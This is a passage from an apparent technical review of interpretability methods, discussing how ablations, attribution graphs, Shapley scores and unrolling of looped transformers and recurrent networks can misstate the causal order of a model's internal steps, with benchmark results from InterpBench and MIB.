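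An activation can contain an answer that the model never uses, so this order is only suggestive. Biran and colleagues therefore added an intervention called back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and continues the run from there. They reasoned that a model may fail a two-step question because it identifies Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. Back-patching lets the model use those earlier layers again.

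They tried back-patching on questions where the model knew both facts separately but failed to combine them. At least one back-patch produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and the token. But a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The researchers could identify the best pair only afterwards. The result shows that the earlier layers often could have completed the answer. This is consistent with the model running out of layers before it finished a sequence of steps, but it is weaker evidence that the model failed for that reason.

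Kapl and colleagues added computation by repeating a block of four middle layers. This as much as doubled the accuracy of depth-grown models on a word-copying task, but it rarely helped an ordinary transformer.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to longer questions, with up to four steps, and the results complicated earlier findings. The table shows the average layer at which each answer first became readable in Llama 3 8B.

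| Steps in the question | First intermediate answer, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The answers became readable in the expected order for two-step questions, but for four-step questions the final answer became readable before the first intermediate one. The reversal was less complete in GPT-J, where the first intermediate answer still became readable first on average at every question length.

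Liu and colleagues conclude that models do not work through the steps strictly in order. In their account, early layers recall many associated facts at once, including likely final answers, and later attention layers select the facts relevant to the question. An early candidate answer can then influence the final answer without any intermediate step.

They tested this by corrupting activations. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers near the end of the prompt did more damage than corrupting the subject, especially for longer questions. In Llama 3, it did much less. So the model with the clearest reversal seems to depend less on its early guess, and the layer at which an answer becomes readable doesn't reliably show when the model uses it. The choice of questions may also have contributed. Liu and colleagues required the model to answer the full question and each separate step correctly, but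 it could still have guessed the final answer from a few words.

### Causes that hide each other

Even when a network uses a step, removing that step may not change the answer. Mueller illustrates two ways this can happen with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In the first, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either one alone would have broken the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the second, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed.

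The table gives the output of two small networks with the same structure as the stories. In the overdetermined network, A and B are both 1, and the output is 1 if either is. In the preemption network, A is 1 and keeps B at 0, but B switches on if A is removed. The last column describes a backup that replaces only 70% of A's contribution.

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption, full backup | Preemption, 70% backup |
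|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Remove B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A, hold B at its normal value | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Single removals miss both causes in the first two columns. Mueller expects them to find the first cause in preemption and miss only the backup, but that happens only if the backup is incomplete, as in the last column. Even then, the test understates A's importance. The final row distinguishes preemption, where A affects B and the two are therefore ordered, from overdetermination, where they have no order.

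Language models do contain backups. Yavuz and Mueller both cite the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which take over when researchers remove the attention heads that normally do the job. They also cite the Hydra effect, named by McGrath and colleagues, in which later layers compensate for the removal of an earlier one. Because of this self-repair, an ablation measures both what the removed part normally does and how the network responds to its removal. An attribution graph, by contrast, includes only active features, so it omits any backup that is inactive on the original prompt.

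Removing parts together helps uncover hidden causes if one reads the result correctly. When either of two parts is enough to produce the output, removing both does more damage than the sum of the separate removals, because removing only one does none. For an AND gate or a chain, removing both does less damage than the sum, because removing either one already destroys the output.

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed groups of features from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Removing two related features together had about 74% of the summed effect of removing each separately, and removing three had about 59%. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that deepens with each added feature. But if the features were redundant causes, removing them together would have had a larger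 effect than the sum of the separate removals. The result fits better with features that depend on one another, or with later activations that had already fallen as far as they could.

### The Lion King neurons

Cammarata changed Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* by removing 18 neurons that came from an attribution graph. As Yavuz recounts, the model normally answered "Scar". Without those neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

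The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether the model needs all 18 neurons or whether other neurons could have the same effect. Yavuz investigated this in three smaller models with questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counted as flipped if the model then scored the intermediate answer higher than the correct one.

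Yavuz again tested every subset of the 12 neurons. The medians below are calculated from the sizes Yavuz lists.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median size of the smallest subset that flips the answer | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two disjoint subsets that each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

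Disjoint subsets share no neurons, so a report that listed only one would leave out another that works just as well. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest working subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

These neurons were more specific to their question than the capital-city neurons in Yavuz's first study. Their median effect was 152% to 189% of the margin between the two answers on their own question, but only 9% to 18% on a different two-step question. However, activations copied from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, so much of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba".

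The flips do not establish an order either. The activations came from a prompt with a different question, so the swap may change which question the model answers instead of undoing its second step. Yavuz also intervened only at the last token, but Biran and colleagues found that models usually compute the intermediate answer at an earlier one.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Among questions with a margin below 4, 13 of 15 had them, compared with 4 of 13 above that. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen and describes the finding as exploratory. The two groups also contain different questions.

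Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 1.8, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group divides into three disjoint subsets that each work. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine of the same neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. A scaled sum of the neurons' separate effects fit the results for subsets well (R² of 0.84 to 0.90), although the joint effects were somewhat smaller than the plain sums. The disjoint subsets may therefore be parts of one large sum rather than separate backup mechanisms.

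### Removing every combination

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they infer what brain areas do from the effects of strokes. One of their methods, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, considers damage to many combinations of areas instead of one area at a time. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives the same formula for neurons:

φᵢ = (1/N) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|).

N is the number of parts, and S runs over every subset of the parts other than i. V(S) is the system's performance when only the parts in S are intact, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The score is the average improvement from restoring part i, with each subset size weighted equally. Suzy and Billy each get 1/2 for the bottle, whereas removing one of them at a time would have given them both 0.

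An exact calculation needs all 2ᴺ combinations of N parts, which is 4,096 for 12 neurons, about 2.2 trillion for 41 brain areas and about 10⁷⁷ for 256 parts of a language model. Researchers can instead restore the parts in a sample of random orders and average the improvement from each part. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* describes this version as suitable for up to 100 parts, though *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas, plus one part for the rest of the brain. Even one random order of 256 parts requires measuring performance 256 more times, each over a whole test set.

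Neuroscientists also cannot choose which areas a stroke damages. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used the real damage patterns of 581 patients but invented the brain function, so they knew which areas it depended on. The Shapley method had to predict performance for unobserved combinations of damaged areas, yet it was consistently more accurate than two methods that examined one area at a time. Those two methods identified several irrelevant areas as important even when only one area mattered. A stroke often damages neighbouring areas together, so an irrelevant area can seem to matter because it was damaged along with a relevant one. Someone studying a neural network can avoid this by removing parts independently.

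In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored the 256 experts (groups of neurons) in the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x7B on simple arithmetic. They then removed some experts and tested the model on word problems. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing a single high-scoring expert reduced it about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. So the computation was spread unevenly, but not confined to a few indispensable experts.

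Training affects how widely a computation spreads across neurons. Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 most important of 200 neurons from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in those trained without it.

These scores find redundant causes better than single removals do, but they contain no information about order. A and B each score 1/2 if they are overdetermining causes, if they form an AND gate, or if they form a chain in which B copies A and passes the result on. The separate measurements V(S) distinguish overdetermination from the other two cases, because only in overdetermination is one intact part enough to produce the output. As with ablation, telling the AND gate from the chain requires measuring whether removing A changes B.

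### A chain, a set or a sum

A chain is the right explanation when earlier steps affect the answer by changing later ones. Mueller gives two conditions, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, that together guarantee that A affects C in a chain A → B → C. Each possible value of B must result from some value of A, and every route from A to C must pass through B. Few single neurons are likely to meet these conditions, but a group, such as all the Texas neurons, is more likely to. If some of the influence still bypasses the group, the chain should include an estimate of how much.

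A step can belong in a chain even if removing it barely changes the final answer. Mueller re-examined a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M. The original search kept only features that affected the output, so its feature for "next in the sequence" seemed to have no earlier causes. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead and found earlier steps, in which features for single numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences.

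When parts of a network can replace one another, it is better to report the smallest sets of parts that are enough to produce the effect, and to note whether any of these sets are disjoint. Listing the parts one after another would suggest that they act in sequence when they are alternatives. For a backup, the report should also give the condition under which it switches on.

A weighted sum fits best when changing several parts together has close to the total effect of changing each separately, as was roughly true of Yavuz's neurons. Predicting whether the answer changes also requires the margin. If layers contribute to such a sum without responding to one another, they can be reordered, and an arrow between them would be an artefact.

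One explanation may need more than one of these forms. The Texas step could be a sum over forty neurons in several layers, any thirty of which are enough, and still come before the Austin step. In that case, removing a few of the neurons or swapping two neighbouring layers would hardly affect the answer, but replacing the whole group's activations with those for California should change it to Sacramento.

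## Networks with loops: what happens when recurrence is unrolled

A recurrent network, unlike an ordinary transformer in a single forward pass, runs the same parts repeatedly and feeds their results back in, so two parts can affect each other. An explanation that arranges these parts in a chain has to put one of them first, even if neither comes first in the network.

### Turning a loop into a chain

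Researchers usually trace causes through a loop by unrolling it, which means drawing one copy of the network for each time step, with arrows from each copy to later ones. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) illustrate this with a network of three areas that send signals forwards, backwards and to themselves. Unrolled over three time steps, it becomes a network of nine areas in which every arrow points forwards and many connections are copies of one another. Any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps can be unrolled into a network without loops that gives the same output for every input.

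A system with two variables shows what unrolling keeps and what it loses. At each step, the system calculates new values x′ and y′ from the current x and y:

x′ = 0.5y + 1 and y′ = 0.5x.

The values stop changing when x = 4/3 and y = 2/3. Each variable then helps keep the other constant, because x is computed as half of y plus a constant input of 1, and y is computed as half of x.

If we number the steps, the unrolled graph contains the chain

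x₁ → y₂ → x₃ → y₄ → x₅.

Unrolling preserves the order of events in time, and every arrow in the unrolled graph is correct. For example, the value of y at step 4 did help to produce x at step 5. But the loop has no beginning, so the start of the reported chain depends on how far back the analyst traces. Tracing x₅ back one step gives a chain that starts with y, while tracing it back two steps gives one that starts with x. The Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened each other over successive layers raise the same problem in a network without recurrence.

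### One push or a steady hold

The measured importance of y depends on when and for how long the analyst intervenes. For example, when the system is at rest, the analyst could set y to 0 only at step 0, or at every step from step 0 on.

| Step | x if y is 0 once | x if y stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.000 |
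| 5 | 1.313 | 1.000 |

After the single change, x falls by 1/3, recovers, falls by 1/12, recovers again and falls by 1/48, and the effect eventually fades to nothing. If the analyst instead holds y at 0, x stays at 1. At step 5 the hold has 16 times the effect of the single change, and at step 4 the single change has no effect at all. *Cyclic Causal Structures*, a draft textbook chapter, distinguishes "point" interventions, like the single change, from "sustained" ones, like the hold. A score for a part inside a loop means little unless the analyst reports which kind of intervention they used and when they measured the result.

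The unrolled graph is exact. It predicts every number in the table, because holding y at 0 means setting all of its copies to 0. This is an advantage over tracing a transcoder, which only approximates the network. Exactness justifies any claim about particular steps, such as "setting y to 0 at step 0 lowers x by 1/3 at step 1". But it does not justify the claim that y comes before x, or that y matters little because changing one copy of it had little effect. The copies exist only in the diagram. As van Bergen and Kriegeskorte note, a working recurrent network can reuse one connection at every step, so cutting that connection would remove all of its copies at once.

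An unrolled graph also covers only the steps drawn in it. To find where a loop will settle, we have to solve its equations together. In *Physics-constrained differentiable causal discovery of constitutive mechanisms through boundary value problems*, Kraus (2026) models materials that weaken with heat and moisture. Kraus keeps the graph free of loops by spreading the feedback between a material's internal states over successive time steps, and describes this as a modelling choice. But to predict how a whole plate behaves in a new climate, Kraus still has to solve the full loop, in which damage changes the stress, the stress changes the strain, and the strain causes more damage.

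### The order of a system at rest

In 1953 the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a way to find the causal order in a set of equations. Druzdzel and Simon, in *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013, first published in 1993), explain that each equation must describe a single mechanism, and that the analyst must decide which variables get their values from outside the system. The procedure then has three steps:

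1. Find the smallest groups of equations that have a solution on their own.
2. Solve them and substitute the results into the remaining equations.
3. Repeat until no equations remain.

A variable from an earlier round is a cause of any later variable whose equation contains it. Druzdzel and Simon apply this to drunk driving. The share of drunk drivers comes from outside the model, a second equation links it to the number of accidents, and a third links accidents to the death rate. The causal order therefore runs from the share of drunk drivers to accidents to the death rate.

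Sometimes the smallest group contains several equations. *Causal Mechanism-based Model Construction* (2013) calls this a "strongly coupled component" and says it usually represents feedback. At rest, x and y form such a group because each of their equations contains both unknowns, so neither can be solved alone. Simon's procedure puts the constant input before the pair and assigns no order between x and y. This describes the resting system better than a chain that starts with either one.

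The causal order depends on which variables the modeler treats as coming from outside the system. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, illustrate this with an equation in which a room's temperature equals the reading on its thermometer. Whichever of the two comes from outside the system causes the other. If neither does, the equation gives no causal direction.

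Their main example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, and it shows that order can also depend on the timescale. From moment to moment, a higher water level raises the pressure at the drain, which makes the water flow out faster:

level → pressure → outflow.

Once the level is steady, the outflow must equal the inflow. The outflow and the size of the drain then determine the pressure, and the pressure determines the level:

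outflow → pressure → level.

If we move the tub to the moon, the weaker gravity lowers the pressure at first, so less water leaves and the level rises until the pressure returns to its original value. In the end, only the level has changed. The first chain describes what happens along the way, and the second describes how the resting values depend on one another. Weinberger (2019) argues that many causal models that seem timeless hold only at a particular timescale.

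A cyclic causal model keeps the arrows in both directions, so we have to solve the whole system again after an intervention. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) develops the theory. Blom and colleagues' results on interventions assume that the relevant equations have exactly one solution both before and after the change, which is not always true. For example, if we replace y′ = 0.5x with y′ = 2x, a resting state would require x = x + 1, which is impossible. The values keep growing, so there is no resting state to explain, even though the unrolled graph is still exact at every step.

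### Changing a concept in a looped language model

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two looped language models. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to make a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that runs repeatedly (16 times in this study), and two closing layers. The core also receives the output of the opening layers on every pass. Unrolled, Ouro has 192 layers and Huginn has 68.

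The Jacobian lens measures how a small change at one layer affects a later target layer, averaged over 1,000 texts. Researchers use it to translate activations into words and to find the direction that represents a word. Wang and Reid took questions that require an intermediate concept, swapped that concept for another along these directions, and counted how often the answer changed to match in 192 trials per condition.

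| Loops changed in Ouro | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |

An ordinary transformer, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 42%. The ranking of the single loops is uncertain because the error range for loop 3 runs from 23% to 36%, but changing all three remaining loops clearly worked best.

The single changes failed for different reasons. When a change to loop 2 failed, it had usually worked at first. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 among possible next tokens by the end of loop 2, then fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. This resembles the single change to y, whose effect faded. When a change to loop 4 failed, the original answer was already in first place as the loop began, and the change raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. Loop 4 is the last loop, so no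 later loop could have undone the change.

Removing a concept gave a similar result. When Wang and Reid removed its direction in loop 2 alone, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed the ten directions that best reconstructed the activations, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. The number of directions does not fully explain the damage, because removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers intact. Later loops can apparently rebuild one missing concept from what remains, but not a whole group of related ones. An analyst who removed only the single direction could therefore easily have concluded that Ouro does not use the concept in loop 2.

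Huginn maintains its concepts differently. Once it has worked out an intermediate answer, it keeps recomputing that answer from its input, so the answer remains readable on every later pass. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing the input that Huginn receives on each pass with the input for a different prompt. In all 30 tests the final answer changed to fit the new prompt, even when the replacement began at pass 12 of 16. When they cut off the input after pass 7, the intermediate answer became unreadable almost immediately. The two-variable system also depends on its constant input, without which both x and y would fade to zero.

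### When the lens creates the trend

In the same study, a measurement method clearly produced an order that the network lacks. Wang and Reid counted how often words related to the prompt appeared in Huginn's activations, and the count seemed to rise with each pass, as if the model were accumulating concepts.

The cause was the spacing of the lens targets. The lens reads Huginn's activations reliably only within about two passes of its target, and the first set of lenses had targets only at the end of passes 4, 8, 12 and 16. Some activations were therefore much further from their target than others. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every pass, the count levelled off after the first few passes. It stayed between 31 and 44 across eleven consecutive passes and rose to 92 only in the closing layers.

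The derivatives behind the lens are exact for the unrolled network, but this did not prevent the mistake. Exactness also did not help when Wang and Reid aimed a single lens at Ouro's last layer. With that lens they found only punctuation in the first three loops, while with lenses aimed at the end of each loop they found relevant concepts from loop 2 onwards. For a riddle about the currency of a country shaped like a boot, loop 1 contained words such as "footwear", and loop 2 already contained "Italy". Over long distances, the effects of a small change vary so much between texts that they mostly cancel when averaged. An average of exact derivatives can therefore be close to zero even when the effect is strong in every text.

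Unrolling also reveals more than a single total when researchers ask which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) splits a standard influence score into one score per loop, and these add up exactly to the original. A training example with an influence of +3 through early loops and −3 through late ones would look irrelevant under the usual score, because its total is zero.

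### Loops that settle into a cycle

A model that keeps looping may eventually repeat the same internal states. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for up to 128 passes. In Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops, the activations after each layer soon stopped changing from one pass to the next. Different layers settled at different values, so each pass went through the same cycle of states. In the fourth model, a smaller version of Ouro, the activations kept drifting.

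If a full pass through the loop ends in the state it started in, the network cycles, because the first layer receives the same input as last time and gives the same output, and so does each layer after it. The attention patterns also repeat.

After a model has settled, its layers still run in order within each pass, but the pass number no longer matters. An explanation in which the model identifies Texas on pass 40 and its capital on pass 41 would be wrong, because both passes do the same thing. Earlier passes can differ. In Huginn, simple classifiers trained to pick the right answer from the activations improved over about the first ten passes before levelling off.

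Feeding the input back in on every pass seems to help models settle. Blayney and colleagues tested networks with random weights and found that most designs were stable with this repeated input and none were stable without it. They also trained small models with a single number, ρ, that set how much of the state carried over from one pass to the next. With ρ = 0.25, the model behaved consistently even when run for many more passes than in training. With ρ = 1, its activations kept growing and its predictions got worse.

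If a loop returns to the same state after small disturbances, a change made on one pass will fade, just as the single change to y did. An intervention may therefore have a small effect because the loop is stable, not because the part it changed is unimportant.

### A loop that works through steps in order

Some looped models do follow a chain. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examined small models that answer questions by following a series of made-up facts. Each question gives a starting entity and a list of relations, much like "the employer of the spouse of A". The intermediate entities became readable in the order of the chain.

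To check that the model uses them, the researchers intervened during one of the model's six passes on questions with ten relations. They replaced the part of the activation that identified the current entity with the corresponding part from another question, which had reached a different entity but had the same relations left to follow.

After one more pass, the next two entities had changed to match in 81% to 98% of cases when the intervention was on pass 2, 3 or 4. The third had changed in 31% to 71%, and the fourth was almost unaffected. By the end, the model gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases. When the replacement came from a question that reached the same entity by a different route, the model kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time.

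Changing one entity altered the later ones in turn, which is strong evidence of a real functional order. The result also shows that a single change does not always fade in a looped model. But one pass could carry the change forward by two or three entities, so counting passes would give the wrong number of steps.

Training can also affect the loop at which a fact becomes readable. In separate models that recalled single facts, the facts became readable gradually when training scored only the last loop. When Massoli and colleagues then trained versions with a score and a separate readout for every loop, nearly all the information was readable after the first loop in all eight set-ups. The recall task itself therefore does not require a gradual build-up.

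### Planning from both ends

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly explains how a recurrent network plays it. The network has three layers, runs them three times before each move, and carries its activations over to the next move.

Many of the network's activations form grids that match the board. A high value on a square in a "down" grid means that the plan is to push a box down from that square. To test whether these grids store the plan, the researchers erased what the grids carried over from the previous step but let the network recalculate their values from the current board. This cuts the loop but leaves the grids in place. Erasing the memory of all 59 plan grids reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing it for the 37 other grids reduced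 the share by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan grids.

The network builds its plan from both ends. Some of its weights extend a path forwards from a box, one square at a time, and others extend a path backwards from a target. Obstacles such as walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues found both kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points. They also saw paths grow from both ends in individual puzzles. The network may therefore work out the last push before the middle ones, in which case a chain that listed the pushes in order of play would give the wrong order of computation.

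When two routes are equally good, the network selects one through mutual suppression. In one puzzle, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. The "down" and "right" activations on its square suppressed each other until the slightly stronger one shut the other off. When the researchers cut the connections between these activations, both plans stayed active. An unrolled graph could start with either activation suppressing the other, but in the network neither comes first. A better explanation would describe the mutual suppression and what made one activation slightly stronger.

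In other puzzles, timing decides which path the network chooses. The network does not seem to store path lengths, but it usually chooses the shorter path because that one finishes connecting the box to the target first. The researchers used this timing effect to make it choose a longer route. An unrolled graph preserves these timing differences, which a diagram of the final state would leave out.

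### Text that feeds back into the model

Ordinary language models also loop, even though their layers run only once per token. The model adds each token it writes to its input and runs again to produce the next one. This lets it write out intermediate steps. Massoli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model with m loops can simulate m such steps internally.

Written text is easier to order than x and y because a token does not change once the model has written it. Later tokens depend on earlier ones but not the reverse, so the unrolled chain has a real beginning in the prompt. But an attribution graph usually explains one token and takes all the earlier ones as given. If a model answers the Dallas question by writing "Dallas is in Texas, so the capital is Austin", a graph for "Austin" may have a strong arrow from the written word "Texas", but it cannot explain why the model wrote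 "Texas".

To find out how the question affected the answer, we can change "Dallas" to "Oakland" and run two tests. If we keep the rest of the model's sentence fixed, we measure the direct effect, which bypasses the written step. If we let the model rewrite the whole sentence, we measure the total effect. The model might still answer "Austin" in the first test but "Sacramento" in the second, which would show that the question acts through the written reasoning. An analyst who ran only the first test might conclude that the city in the question does not matter.

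The second test is harder to run. Models often sample tokens at random, so the text can change even without an intervention, and the analyst has to fix the random choices or average over many runs. The new sentence may also have different words in different positions, so there is no obvious way to match activations between the two runs. Gradients do not help, because a small change in probability either leaves the chosen token the same or replaces it with another.

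Changing a written word is a sustained intervention, since the word remains in the input for every later token. Changing an activation while the model processes one token may be more like a one-time intervention, because at the next token the model can attend to the original text again and recompute the same concept, much as Ouro's later loops did.

A model can also pick words in a different order from the one in which it writes them. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it. An attribution graph for the rhyme alone takes the rest of the line as given, so it can show those words leading to the rhyme, but not that the planned rhyme helped determine them.

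## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody designed the steps by which Claude picks a rhyme, so a wrong account of them can be hard to spot. Researchers can work around this by running an attribution method on a network whose steps they already know, running it on a network that has learned nothing, or using an explanation to predict the result of an intervention nobody has tried yet.

### Hand-built LSTMs

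In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) tested five attribution methods on LSTMs after setting all their weights by hand. LSTMs are recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory. One task was to report whether a string contains an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it, or any of the similar pairs bc, cd and dc. Hao built two networks for this task, and both classify every string correctly. One counts letters and completed pairs. The other is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a few states and updates its state with each letter.

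In the string "aacb", the two a's and the b matter and the c does not. Occlusion, which replaces a letter with zeros to see what changes, gave both a's a score of zero on the counting network. Either a is enough to complete the pair, so each masks the other's effect, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks.

To compare the methods, Hao repeatedly removed the letter with the highest score and recalculated the scores, until the string contained no pairs. The table gives the share of the string removed by then, so lower is better. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the units that contributed.

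| Method | Counting network | State machine |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Plain derivative | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Derivative times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Removing letters at random | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on one network and did little better than chance on the other. This is consistent with implementation invariance, which guarantees equal scores only for networks with equal outputs. The two networks agree on the classification but not on the exact output values behind it.

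Occlusion did best on the state machine because replacing a letter with zeros resets the machine to its starting state, which also erases the effect of every earlier letter. The score therefore depends on whether the later letters alone would get a different answer from the full string, so it would be wrong to read it as the importance of one letter.

Tests like these can show when a method credits inputs the network didn't use or misses ones it did, but they can't detect a false causal chain, because a heat map doesn't show which steps cause which. The methods may also do worse in these tests than they would on trained networks, since Hao used very large weights that make many derivatives almost zero.

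### Transformers with a planted circuit

Researchers need transformers with known circuits to test methods that draw connections. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a tool that compiles readable programs into transformer weights, like those of the small letter-counting model described earlier. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the resulting networks are unrealistic because most of their weights and activations are zero and they never store several features in the same units.

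InterpBench contains 86 small transformers with more natural weights. To make one, Gupta and colleagues assign each step of a program to a component, such as an attention head. They then train the transformer to pass the test used in causal abstraction, in which swapping a component's activation between two inputs must have the same effect as swapping the value of the corresponding step in the program.

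In an earlier version of this training, components without an assigned step could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by swapping those components' activations too and penalising any change in the output. The trained models passed both kinds of swap test on all the validation data.

Even so, the planted circuit may not fully describe how the network works. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their means, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some others mattered too. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely accurate or that zero ablation may be unreliable. Another possible explanation is that their training method lets components outside the circuit contribute a constant signal, which zeroing removes but mean replacement preserves, as with Yavuz's capital-city neurons.

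On 16 of these models, ACDC, which tests connections one by one, did best at finding the planted connections, though EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did poorly. The models had unusually small gradients, possibly because of their training, and small gradients would put plain EAP at a disadvantage.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models will not give faithful results on the best language models. That is reasonable, but EAP's failure might be specific to the way they trained these models. A method's success on them is even harder to extrapolate, because each model runs only one small program, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many tasks at once.

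### Good scores without the right connections

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on a transformer with a planted circuit for the Mary and John task, and on ordinary language models. The first column of results below gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen connection in the planted circuit higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the expected result of guessing. The second column gives the gap in GPT-2 small between the behaviour of the circuit each method finds and that of the full model, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best.

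| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | Gap in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending token representations | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations inside the network | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |

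Patching each connection had the best score on GPT-2 and the worst on the planted circuit, where it did worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They ran the method on fewer examples because it is slow, and it measures each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

The two columns show that a method's success at reproducing one network's behaviour is weak evidence that it finds the true connections in another. Because the columns come from different networks, they do not prove that the GPT-2 circuits have the wrong connections. Information flow routes showed the opposite pattern, ranking the planted connections about as well as EAP-IG but reproducing GPT-2's behaviour poorly.

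The ranking of methods is also uncertain. The test used only one planted circuit, and even random scores gave 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.81 may mean little. Plain EAP did about as well as EAP-IG here, despite its poor results on the 16 InterpBench models. If the ranking changes from one small network to another, it could easily change again in a large one.

Later methods have mostly improved the match with the model's behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Averaging several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign when the entrants resampled the prompts. Discarding these connections reduced the gap in GPT-2 to 0.02, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

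Another entry scored whole paths from input to output, which is closer to what is needed to support a claim about order. Its gap was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen 2.5 on the same task. The published results for the new methods don't include scores on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they also find more of the true connections.

In principle, a planted circuit can expose all three errors, because researchers know which steps exist and which run in parallel. But a single ranking score hides most of this detail. A method could score well overall and still miss the one connection that turns two parallel routes into a chain. The benchmark would be more useful for studying causal order if it reported which connections each method got wrong.

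### Networks with nothing to find

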